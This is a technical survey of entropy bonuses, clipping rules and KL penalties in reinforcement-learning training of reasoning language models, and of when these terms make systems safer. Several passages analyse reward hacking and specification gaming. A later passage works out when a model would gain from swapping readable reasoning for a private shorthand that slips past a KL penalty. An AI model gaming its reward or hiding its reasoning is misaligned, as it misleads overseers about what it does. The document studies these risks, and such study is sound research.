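Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, with no entropy bonus or KL penalty. In every run, entropy fell sharply at the start and then continued towards zero. On average, 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, these shares had reached 94 and 93 per cent, so the remaining two-thirds of the training improved accuracy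 little.

Accuracy R and entropy H followed a simple curve:

R = b − a·exp(H)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.75, for example, accuracy is 20 per cent at an entropy of 0.6, 42 per cent at 0.1, and at most 45 per cent, at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training for one family of models and used it to forecast the next 200. Their forecasts of final accuracy were off by about 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

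A good forecast doesn't show that lower entropy causes higher accuracy. Both quantities change steadily during training, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues say that other researchers have seen different patterns with different models or data from other policies. When Cui's team later controlled entropy directly, they found no relationship between its level and the model's performance.

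They have a firmer explanation of why entropy falls. For a small update, the change in entropy at a given point in the text is roughly

ΔH ≈ −η·Cov(log π(a), A(a))

where η is the step size and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. (This is the version for an idealised form of policy gradient.) Suppose a model chooses one token 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, and only the common one leads to a correct answer. The covariance is 0.198, so an update with η = 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.02 from its starting value of 0.325. If only the rare token is correct, the same update raises the entropy by about 0.02.

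A model that already has some ability is usually right when it is confident, so the covariance is mostly positive and entropy keeps falling. Updates that make unlikely tokens less likely also lower entropy. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) sorts updates by whether the token was likely and whether its probability rose or fell, and finds that two of the four combinations lower entropy and two raise it.

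Low entropy also slows learning, whether or not the model's preferred answer is right. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, the gradient is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better option. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.01, where the model almost always picks the worse option. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) connects low entropy with small gradients in general.

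Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports an entropy collapse in a four-billion-parameter model that was learning to answer questions with a search tool. With no entropy control, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. The model's attempts at each question grew more alike, so GRPO had smaller differences in reward to learn from, and more training only reinforced the narrow set of behaviours that remained. The failure was easy to miss because the program kept running normally.

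### Why a plain entropy bonus misfires

Cui and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, an entropy bonus, at four weights. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus had little effect, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't make the model more accurate than the alternatives. Verma tried two strengths on the search agent. The larger bonus made its output incoherent, and the smaller one didn't keep entropy stable either.

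Vocabulary size helps to explain why the usable range is so narrow, because many very unlikely wrong tokens can have a large combined probability. Suppose one token out of 150,000 is right, and choosing any other lowers the chance of a correct final answer by 5 percentage points. By the exponential-tilt formula, the optimal policy with α = 0.002 gives the wrong tokens a combined probability of 0.0002 per cent. That rises to 0.9 per cent at α = 0.003 and 87 per cent at α = 0.005. With only ten tokens to choose from, the combined probability at α = 0.005 would be 0.04 per cent.

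No single weight suits every token, either. If a wrong choice lowered the success rate by 50 percentage points instead of 5, the bonus could be ten times as large without making that choice more likely. Where several words would do equally well, even a tiny bonus spreads the probability among them.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *TRE* that the risk from invalid tokens grows with answer length. If a probability of ε leaks to invalid tokens at each step, and one invalid token ruins an answer, an answer of T tokens survives with probability (1 − ε)^T. A leak of 0.01 per cent per step would ruin 0.3 per cent of 32-token answers, 5 per cent of 512-token answers and 34 per cent of 4,096-token answers. A bonus that is harmless in a short task could therefore be destructive in a long one.

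They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model under different limits on answer length. In Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy when answers could have at most 32 tokens. At a limit of 512, even the smaller weight no longer helped. A weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points at the shorter limit. At the longer limit, it lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, from 64.12 per cent without a bonus to almost zero. On MATH, a set of competition problems, mild bonuses helped at a limit of 512 tokens, but every bonus reduced accuracy at limits of 4,096 and above.

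These results fit the argument in direction, but mild bonuses lowered accuracy only slightly. With the limit at 8,192 tokens, a bonus weight of 0.001 lowered accuracy on MATH from 57.0 to 56.6 per cent. The loss would have been far larger if leaked tokens had ruined a third of the answers. Either very little probability leaks at this weight, or the model recovers from most of its odd tokens, or its answers are usually much shorter than the limit. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the same bonus slightly improved accuracy on both tasks, which answer length alone can't explain.

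### Changing the clip

Some of the collapse comes from clipping, a safeguard in PPO and GRPO. These algorithms stop raising a token's probability once it is a set proportion, usually 20 per cent, above its value when the model generated the attempt. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012, but one with a probability of 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never applies. Clipping therefore restricts how much the probability of rare tokens can rise when they lead to correct answers, but doesn't restrict common ones.

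*DLER* (2025) reports that the clipped tokens are often improbable ones that begin a new reasoning step. A modification called Clip-Higher raises the upper limit, typically to 28 per cent. A token would then need at least 16 rounds of updates, instead of 22, to go from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5.

Clipping can change entropy even when the reward contains no information. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses training on random rewards and proves that, under certain conditions, the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. The paper also shows that tuning the two limits can prevent entropy collapse in ordinary mathematical training. Low entropy can therefore be a side effect of the algorithm even if nothing in the objective favours it.

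Clip-Higher only delayed the collapse in Verma's search agent. Cui and colleagues found that it raised entropy and accuracy early in training, but training then became unstable and accuracy declined.

### Acting on a few tokens

Cui and colleagues noticed that a tiny share of tokens drives most of the fall in entropy. At the first step of training one model, the average contribution to the covariance was 0.003 per token, while the top 0.02 per cent of tokens averaged 5.65. They proposed two ways to restrain such tokens:

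- **Clip-Cov** leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens, about one token in 5,000, out of the update.
- **KL-Cov** applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance, between one in 500 and one in 5,000. The penalty measures distance from the policy that generated the attempt, so it slows change at those tokens without tying them to the original model.

KL-Cov raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent in a 32-billion-parameter model. Clip-Cov reached 40.4 and 50.3 per cent in the two models, and Clip-Higher reached 38.8 and 47.2 per cent. When entropy had levelled off in the ordinary run, entropy in the KL-Cov run was still more than ten times higher.

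Verma also used Clip-Cov, together with Clip-Higher. The search agent's entropy overshot, swung back and settled near 0.73, then fell slowly to about 0.64 by step 750. Verma interpolated the curve between a few logged points, so the exact size of the swings is uncertain. Even 0.64 is more than three times the entropy at the start of the run that collapsed, so the correction raised entropy as well as preventing its loss.

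The effect on accuracy is harder to judge. The agent scored 66.7 per cent at step 750, but on only about 36 trivia questions. Two later evaluations of the Clip-Cov agent with 500 questions gave 55.6 and 44.0 per cent.

Clip-Cov can also fail badly. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model with it, and accuracy on MATH problems fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000. The model's responses ran on until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Almost every attempt then earned zero reward, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. Clip-Cov could not correct the problem either, because it restrains particular updates but provides no signal to lead a model back to correct answers.

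Huang and colleagues' method keeps an entropy bonus but limits it to plausible tokens. One version, TRE-P, takes the smallest set of tokens that together hold 99 per cent of the probability, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and rewards the entropy within the set. If one token holds 99 per cent, there is no bonus at that step. The thousands of invalid tokens usually fall outside the set, so the bonus does not reward making them more likely.

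The table shows each method's accuracy. "High-entropy tokens only" means updating the model only at the 20 per cent of positions where its predictions are least certain, on the theory that these are the points where its reasoning takes one direction or another.

| Method | MATH, 1.5 billion (%) | Countdown, 1.5 billion (%) | MATH, 7 billion (%) | Countdown, 7 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 57.0 | 64.1 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
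| Plain entropy bonus | 56.6 | 63.2 | 73.7 | 72.6 |
| High-entropy tokens only | 57.2 | 62.8 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| KL-Cov | 58.2 | 66.5 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| TRE-P | 58.3 | 67.0 | 74.3 | 75.3 |

TRE-P scored best in all four columns, though on MATH it gained only about one point over PPO. Its largest relative gain came on a third task, following general instructions, where a learned reward model scored the responses. The same model also provided the training reward, so part of that gain could be reward hacking.

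The size of the trusted set affects the results. TRE-K always rewards entropy between the two most likely tokens, even where only one is right. During Countdown training, the average probability of the model's top choice fell to about 0.67 under TRE-K but recovered to about 0.9 under TRE-P. Entropy rewards cause a similar problem on a larger scale in tasks that need exact actions. Widening the set to the ten most likely tokens lowered the final Countdown score from 66.3 to 65.0 per cent.

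Other methods also treat tokens differently according to the model's certainty. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies a KL penalty only to low-entropy tokens, most strongly where the covariance is high. This leaves uncertain tokens free to change, much as they were when researchers relaxed the penalty to teach a small model longer sums. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes another method, which adds an entropy term to the advantage.

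### How much entropy does a model need?

Researchers disagree about whether a reasoning model needs an entropy bonus. *Reasoning with Exploration* reports positive correlations between entropy and exploratory reasoning. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes work in which models' performance improved when researchers trained them to minimise entropy, and asks whether entropy directly affects performance.

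Yu and colleagues compared six training methods at two model sizes and found no consistent relationship between entropy and accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the final models still solved 61 and 71 per cent of MATH problems. In the smaller model, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy and some of the lowest entropy at the end of training, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and did worse. Small differences in ranking mean little because each combination used only one random seed, but the near-zero result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models generally need high entropy.

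They argue that average entropy mixes several kinds of uncertainty. In all 12 final models they examined, token entropy was higher in wrong attempts than in correct ones. For example, if entropy is 0.5 in wrong attempts and 0.2 in correct ones, raising accuracy from 30 to 80 per cent lowers the average from 0.41 to 0.26, even though entropy within each group is unchanged. This fall results from learning, and a bonus could reverse it by bringing back wrong answers.

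Entropy can also fall in a way that removes useful alternatives. Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by mathematical strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, exp(H), where H is the entropy over strategies. If a model uses four strategies equally often, the effective number is 4. If it uses one of them 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, the effective number is 1.2. By this measure, every trained model they could assess had lost some variety. Models that kept more strategies tended to solve more problems when given many attempts, though the researchers treat this link as exploratory.

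This distinction helps reconcile the conflicting results. Lower entropy is harmless when it comes from abandoning wrong answers or redundant wording, but harmful when it removes a strategy needed to solve some problems. Bonuses and targets for token entropy don't distinguish between these cases.

Novelty rewards for language models have the same problem. A model can make a response new by rewording it, much as a curious agent can find endless new images on a television, so the reward would have to depend on new strategies rather than new wording. It would also have to depend on whether a new strategy works, because wrong strategies far outnumber right ones. Results so far are modest. For example, the reward that GX-Chen and colleagues designed for neglected answers increased variety on creative questions only slightly, if at all.

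### Rewarding confidence and agreement

Some researchers do the reverse and reward a model for being confident, which requires no answer key. *No Free Lunch* (2025), a study of rewards that come from the model itself, notes that in training with an answer key, accuracy rises as entropy falls. This raises the question of whether lowering entropy directly would also improve accuracy.

A simple confidence reward gives a response y an amount c·log π(y), which makes it an entropy bonus with the sign reversed. Combined with a KL penalty of weight β greater than c, its optimum is

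π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β − c))

The reward therefore exaggerates the model's existing preferences. If the reference policy gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, c = 0.5β makes the split 69/31 and c = 0.9β makes it 98/2. Once c reaches β, the optimal policy always gives the reference policy's most likely answer, whether or not it is correct.

Sharpening helps when the most likely answer is usually right. Cui and colleagues found that this was broadly true early in training, since the covariance between probability and advantage was high. The covariance was lower on hard problems, where likely answers were less reliably good. A confidence reward is therefore least reliable on the problems where the model most needs to improve.

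Rewarding attempts that match the majority answer has a similar effect. Suppose the model attempts each problem eight times. On 60 per cent of problems, it gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. On the rest, it gives the right answer 45 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 55 per cent of the time, so its accuracy starts at 66 per cent. Under a simple rule that shifts probability towards answers with higher expected reward, accuracy first rises to just under 70 per cent, because the large majorities for right answers grow fastest. It then falls to 60 per cent as the narrow majorities for wrong answers grow too.

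At that point the model gives the same answer on every attempt at a given problem and earns the full reward, although it is wrong on 40 per cent of the problems. More training can't correct this, because attempts that give the same answer all earn the same reward. A designer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement throughout training.

### Training without a KL penalty

Cui and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in their main experiments. They note that most recent recipes include neither this penalty nor an entropy bonus, and cite DAPO, an openly published recipe from 2025, among others. When they added a KL penalty toward the original model, entropy stabilized but accuracy fell.

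One reason to drop the KL penalty is that an answer key is hard to exploit. In tests with an answer key, Ackermann and colleagues found no benefit from the penalty.

The length of the reasoning is another reason, because a KL penalty summed over tokens can outweigh the reward. At β = 0.01, reasoning that diverges from the original model by 0.02 nats per token incurs a penalty of 1.6 over 8,000 tokens, more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

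Removing the KL penalty also removes a defence against instability and against losing answers the original model could produce. Large training runs are often asynchronous. To save time, some machines generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model while others update it, so the model learns from behaviour that differs slightly from its own. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that with highly outdated copies, training on Countdown could become unstable without a penalty, while a correctly implemented penalty of β = 0.005 kept it stable.

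A designer can keep this benefit and still let the model change substantially by periodically resetting the reference policy, as in RLHF. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

### Two estimates of the same divergence

Nobody can calculate the exact KL divergence between two language models over whole responses, because there are far too many possible responses. Training code instead estimates it from the tokens the model generates. With ρ = π_ref/π for the sampled token, the two common estimates are

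K1 = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

K1 and K3 both have the correct average. In the earlier example, π chooses between two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference policy gives each 0.5. K1 is 0.588 for the common option and −1.609 for the rare one, while K3 is 0.143 and 2.391. Weighted by π, both average 0.368 nats. K3 is popular because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

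An update can fail to reduce the divergence even when the estimate of the divergence is correct. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each token and how often each token appears, and a full gradient has to include both effects. Code that adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it captures only the first effect, while code that subtracts the estimate from the reward and treats it as a fixed number captures only the second.

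K1 works when it goes in the reward. In the example, it subtracts 0.588 from the reward for the common option and adds 1.609 to the reward for the rare one, which pulls the probabilities back toward an even split. This placement leaves out an effect that averages zero for K1, so the omission doesn't change the average update.

For the same reason, K1 in the loss does nothing on average. Differentiating it gives the gradient of log π, whose average under π is zero because the probabilities must sum to one. Whatever the value of β, the term only adds noise to the gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) confirmed this in a small simulation, where a policy that was supposed to approach its reference policy drifted further away.

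K3 in the reward is worse, because it can push the model further from the reference policy. In the example, the penalty is 2.391 for the rare option and only 0.143 for the common one. The model already chooses the rare option less often than the reference policy does, and the larger penalty makes it choose that option even less. The penalty then grows, which lowers the probability further.

Putting K3 in the loss, as GRPO popularized, restrains the model, but with a different penalty from the one designers usually intend. Its average gradient at each token is that of forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which limits rare answers with undeservedly high scores less than reverse KL does. Tang and Munos found that training in a simple simulation converged to the optimum for forward KL instead of the optimum of the designer's stated objective. They call this effect incidental because it comes entirely from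 the ρ − 1 term, which is included in K3 to reduce noise.

Shah and colleagues trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on MATH problems with all four combinations.

| Estimate and placement | What the average update does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reduces reverse KL, as intended | Stable, with the best scores |
| K1 in the loss | Applies no penalty | Unstable at several values of β |
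| K3 in the loss | Reduces forward KL at each token | Stable, with lower scores |
| K3 in the reward | Can push the model away from the reference policy | Partial or complete collapse at every β tested |

With β = 0.05, the seven-billion-parameter model's average scores were a relative 6 per cent higher in mathematics and 19 per cent higher in college physics, chemistry and biology when K1 was in the reward than when K3 was in the loss. The other model gained more in mathematics (16 per cent) than in the sciences (4 per cent). K1 in the reward therefore gave better results for both models, but the size of the gain on unfamiliar subjects varied. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many reasoning models produce. Smaller values of β gave better results for both stable combinations.

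The choice matters less when the model stays close to its reference policy, because forward and reverse KL are then nearly equal. Tang and Munos trained an eight-billion-parameter model on MATH with a weak penalty and found that K3 in the loss gave about the same reward at a given divergence as a correct gradient for reverse KL. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, with the two far apart at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL divergence, while K3 in the loss reduced it only slightly.

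Penalizing each token separately in the loss also ignores the divergence that an early token causes later. In the imitation test, gradients that included the later tokens reduced the divergence faster than the best version that treated each token separately.

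## When do these terms make a system safer?

An entropy bonus can make an agent safer when its surroundings change, because training leaves the agent with more than one way to do its task. A KL penalty can preserve a model's existing abilities and safety training. Both benefits depend on conditions that designers can partly check.

### Knowing a second route

Suppose two routes lead to a goal, one with a reward of 10 and the other with a reward of 9. An agent trained on the task reward alone learns to take the better route every time, so it always fails if someone blocks that route. With an entropy bonus of α = 1, the optimal policy takes the other route 27 per cent of the time, so it still reaches the goal on 27 per cent of runs after the better route is blocked. While both routes are open, this lowers the average reward by 0.27. At α = 0.1, the agent takes the worse route only about once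 in 22,000 runs, so it almost always fails if the better route is blocked.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, turned this intuition into theorems. One concerns changes to the reward. An adversary studies the policy and then replaces the reward r with a new reward r̃. For a single decision, the adversary must keep within a budget ε:

log Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ ε

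At α = 1, the adversary can reduce the expected reward to no less than E[r] + H(π) − ε, where ε is its budget. Because the budget is the same for every policy, the policy that maximises reward plus entropy also does best in the worst case. With two actions and a budget of log 4, an agent that always takes the same action can lose almost 1.39 in expected reward, while one that chooses each action half the time can lose at most 0.69.

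The theorem allows no single reward to fall by more than ε, so it covers only modest errors. If a proxy overrates an answer by 5, ε must be at least 5 to include that error, and entropy over two actions can recover at most 0.69 of those 5 points.

The other theorem covers changes in what actions do, such as a push that moves the agent further than before. The new dynamics mustn't make transitions that were likely in training very unlikely. The limit applies on average over a run, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. Eysenbach and Levine prove that an agent maximises a lower bound on its worst-case return if it trains with an entropy reward on a pessimistic version of the task reward:

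r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′ | s, a)

Here T is the number of steps, and r must be positive. The last term rewards the agent for visiting states where the environment is unpredictable, which is the noisy-TV incentive again. This term drops out only if every state is equally noisy. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ordinary entropy-regularised training is robust for the reward that training uses. The theorem also doesn't cover a wall that blocks a previously possible move, because the measured change in dynamics is then infinite.

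Eysenbach and Levine's experiments went beyond these limits. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target, then added an obstacle. An agent trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) had learned many routes and often got around it, while an agent with a deterministic policy almost always hit the obstacle. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the most harmful way to move the hole. Both agents coped with small shifts, only SAC succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither managed larger shifts. When they moved the puck partway through an episode, only the agent with the largest entropy coefficient withstood the bigger disturbances.

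SAC uses both an entropy reward and an entropy cost, so these comparisons don't show which one helps. Yu and colleagues separated the two in a similar test, in which an agent crossed an 8-by-8 area while avoiding two penalty zones, and an L-shaped obstacle appeared only after training. SACLite, which keeps only the entropy cost, averaged a return of 9.68 over 500 episodes, compared with 9.46 for SAC. SACLite also performed well on the adversarial reward from Eysenbach and Levine's theorem.

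The obstacle test covers only one task and the gap is small, but it suggests that designers can get at least some of this robustness from an entropy cost without giving the agent a reason to prolong episodes.

### When a KL penalty guarantees something

A similar argument shows when a KL penalty protects against a faulty proxy reward. Let u be the amount by which the proxy overrates a response. For any policy π,

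E_π[true reward] ≥ E_π[proxy reward] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β·log E_ref[exp(u/β)]

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. The last term doesn't depend on π, so training on the penalised objective raises a lower bound on true reward. Suppose the errors are normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At β = 1, the last term is 0.5, so a policy with a proxy reward of 3 and a divergence of 2 nats has a true reward of at least 0.5.

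At β = 0.01, the last term grows to 50, so the guarantee is of little use. If the errors are heavy-tailed, there is again no guarantee for any β.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method that limits how much more likely any single action can become. A quantilizer ranks a trusted policy's actions by their expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and chooses among those at random in the trusted policy's proportions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the key property: if the trusted policy takes an action with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q. For any harm c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

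expected harm ≤ Σ [D(a)/q]·c(a) = (trusted policy's expected harm)/q

At q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes at most 100 times the trusted policy's expected harm. If the trusted policy causes a disaster once in a million episodes, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 episodes. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the trusted policy is log 100, or 4.6 nats. An agent limited only by a KL budget of 4.6 nats could cause the same disaster in 38 per cent of episodes.

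The same factor limits the benefits, because a brilliant action that the trusted policy takes once in a million episodes also becomes at most 100 times as likely. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies with the same limit on harm.

Designers must trust the policy they start from to avoid harms that their score leaves out. Carey uses k for the average amount of this hidden harm under the trusted policy. A quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q, so with k = 0.02, it can fall short of that score by up to 0.2 at q = 0.1 and up to 2 at q = 0.01. The guarantee allows the score to overstate performance by any amount, but it requires a limit on how much the score understates it. If both kinds of error are unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee. A designer who replaces the trusted policy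 with a learned imitation must also trust the imitation.

Quantilizing each step separately can undo the protection. Suppose a disaster requires three choices, each of which has the highest score at its step but is made by the trusted policy only 1% of the time. The trusted policy causes the disaster in one episode in a million. A 0.01-quantilizer applied at each step causes it in every episode, while one applied to whole plans causes it in at most one in 10,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

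Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was scored on how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximise that score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers earned more true reward than the score-maximising agent in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including the only one with a theoretical guarantee. Quantilizers had to learn from a limited number of human demonstrations, and keeping only the best ones left them with less data.

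Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since it can't make any response more than n times as likely. This caps how much more likely a harmful response can become, but it doesn't stop designers from selecting too hard on a flawed score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, true reward inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger.

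### Forgetting

Training on a new task can make a model worse at old ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

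Divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much each model forgot. It accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96 per cent in a small image-recognition test. In the image test, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels would require the least divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the amount of divergence mattered more than the algorithm.

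These reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the runs' small divergence from the original model to learning from the model's own outputs, which reweights answers it already gives. The experiments therefore support staying close to the original model, but they don't test whether a penalty is a good way to do so. They measured divergence as forward KL, which can stay large under the usual penalty on reverse KL.

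*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit explains 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting. A larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. The divergence was estimated from only 100 examples, so measurement error may explain some of the weakness.

### Preserving safety training

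Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a KL penalty in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They fine-tuned models on mathematics and programming, then measured changes in refusals, truthfulness, bias, attitudes to shutdown and other behaviour. The table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning for two models with three billion parameters each. It counts a measure as clearly shifted if the change passed a statistical test with a margin of five percentage points.

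| KL coefficient β | Average change (percentage points) | Measures clearly shifted, out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 |

A strong KL penalty halved the drift, but less drift isn't always safer, because the penalty preserves safety training only where the original model was already safe. Without a penalty, improvements and deteriorations were about equally common across the full set of models, and the penalty reduced both.

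Across four models, reinforcement learning with checkable answers changed behaviour by an average of 1.53 points, compared with 4.96 for supervised fine-tuning. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the smaller change. They group a model's responses into ways of answering and prove that the KL-penalised optimum leaves average safety unchanged if each way's safety is statistically independent of its success rate.

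This result holds at every β above zero, so it depends mainly on the independence assumption. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to answer cautiously, which is always safe, or carelessly, which is safe half the time, so that 75 per cent of its answers are safe. If the two styles succeed equally often, training doesn't change that figure. But if the careless style succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the cautious one 40 per cent, safety falls to 70 per cent at β = 1 and 51 per cent at β = 0.1.

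Cho and colleagues found that models trained on mathematics and code kept or improved their safety on five sets of harmful prompts. Their comparisons varied the algorithm, model size and subject but not the penalty, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

A KL penalty also applies only to the prompts used in training. If the average KL divergence on a set of prompts is κ, the rate of unsafe answers on those prompts can change by at most √(κ/2), or 10 percentage points at κ = 0.02. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a small divergence in the training format does not limit the change in ordinary chat. Designers could measure and penalise divergence on ordinary chat prompts too.

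*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty that weakens during fine-tuning to suppress unwanted traits that a model would otherwise pick up from its training data. The penalty's strength and timing affect both how well it suppresses these traits and how well the model learns the task.

None of these experiments tested whether a KL penalty keeps a model's reasoning readable, though in principle it can. Suppose a model replaces 1,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning with a private shorthand that adds 2 nats of KL divergence per token. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 2, which is more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. At β = 0.0001, the penalty is only 0.2, so the shorthand increases the net reward if it raises the success rate by more than 20 percentage points. Even readable reasoning could omit the real reasons for an answer.

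### The cost of being unpredictable

The randomness that helps an agent get past an obstacle also makes the agent harder for people to predict. If an agent is equally likely to choose either of two moves at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 equally likely sequences. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) therefore reward predictability. Their objective is the task return minus k times the entropy rate, which is the long-run average uncertainty about the next state given the current one.

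In practice, their algorithm penalises only the randomness in how the environment responds to each action. They prove that a deterministic policy that minimises this quantity also minimises the full entropy rate. Leaving out the agent's own randomness avoids directly discouraging exploration, but in a fully deterministic environment the penalty is then zero even for an agent that moves at random.

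In a simulated motorway, the penalty made cars slow down and stop overtaking. With k = 0.5, average speed was 5.06, compared with 5.62 under ordinary PPO, and episodes lasted 29.6 steps instead of 24.4. Total reward rose from 18.9 to 21.0 and varied much less between episodes, although reward per step fell because the cars drove more slowly.

At a roundabout, the same penalty made cars drive through at a constant high speed. Other traffic made the roundabout the main source of uncertainty, so the agent could reduce the penalty by leaving quickly. This behaviour is easy to predict but not necessarily safe. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also warn that avoiding high-entropy policies may keep an agent from learning the best behaviour.

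Robustness and predictability conflict less if an agent takes one route and switches to another only when it sees an obstacle. But it has to recognise the obstacle, which may require training with blocked routes. Switching off the randomness after training makes an agent more predictable but removes the chance variation that can get it past an obstacle it doesn't recognise.

Randomness also makes testing less informative. If a policy takes a harmful action at random in one episode out of 1,000, 100 test episodes will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. A deterministic policy acts the same way every time it is in the same state, so one test in the right state would reveal the action, provided the testers thought to try that state.
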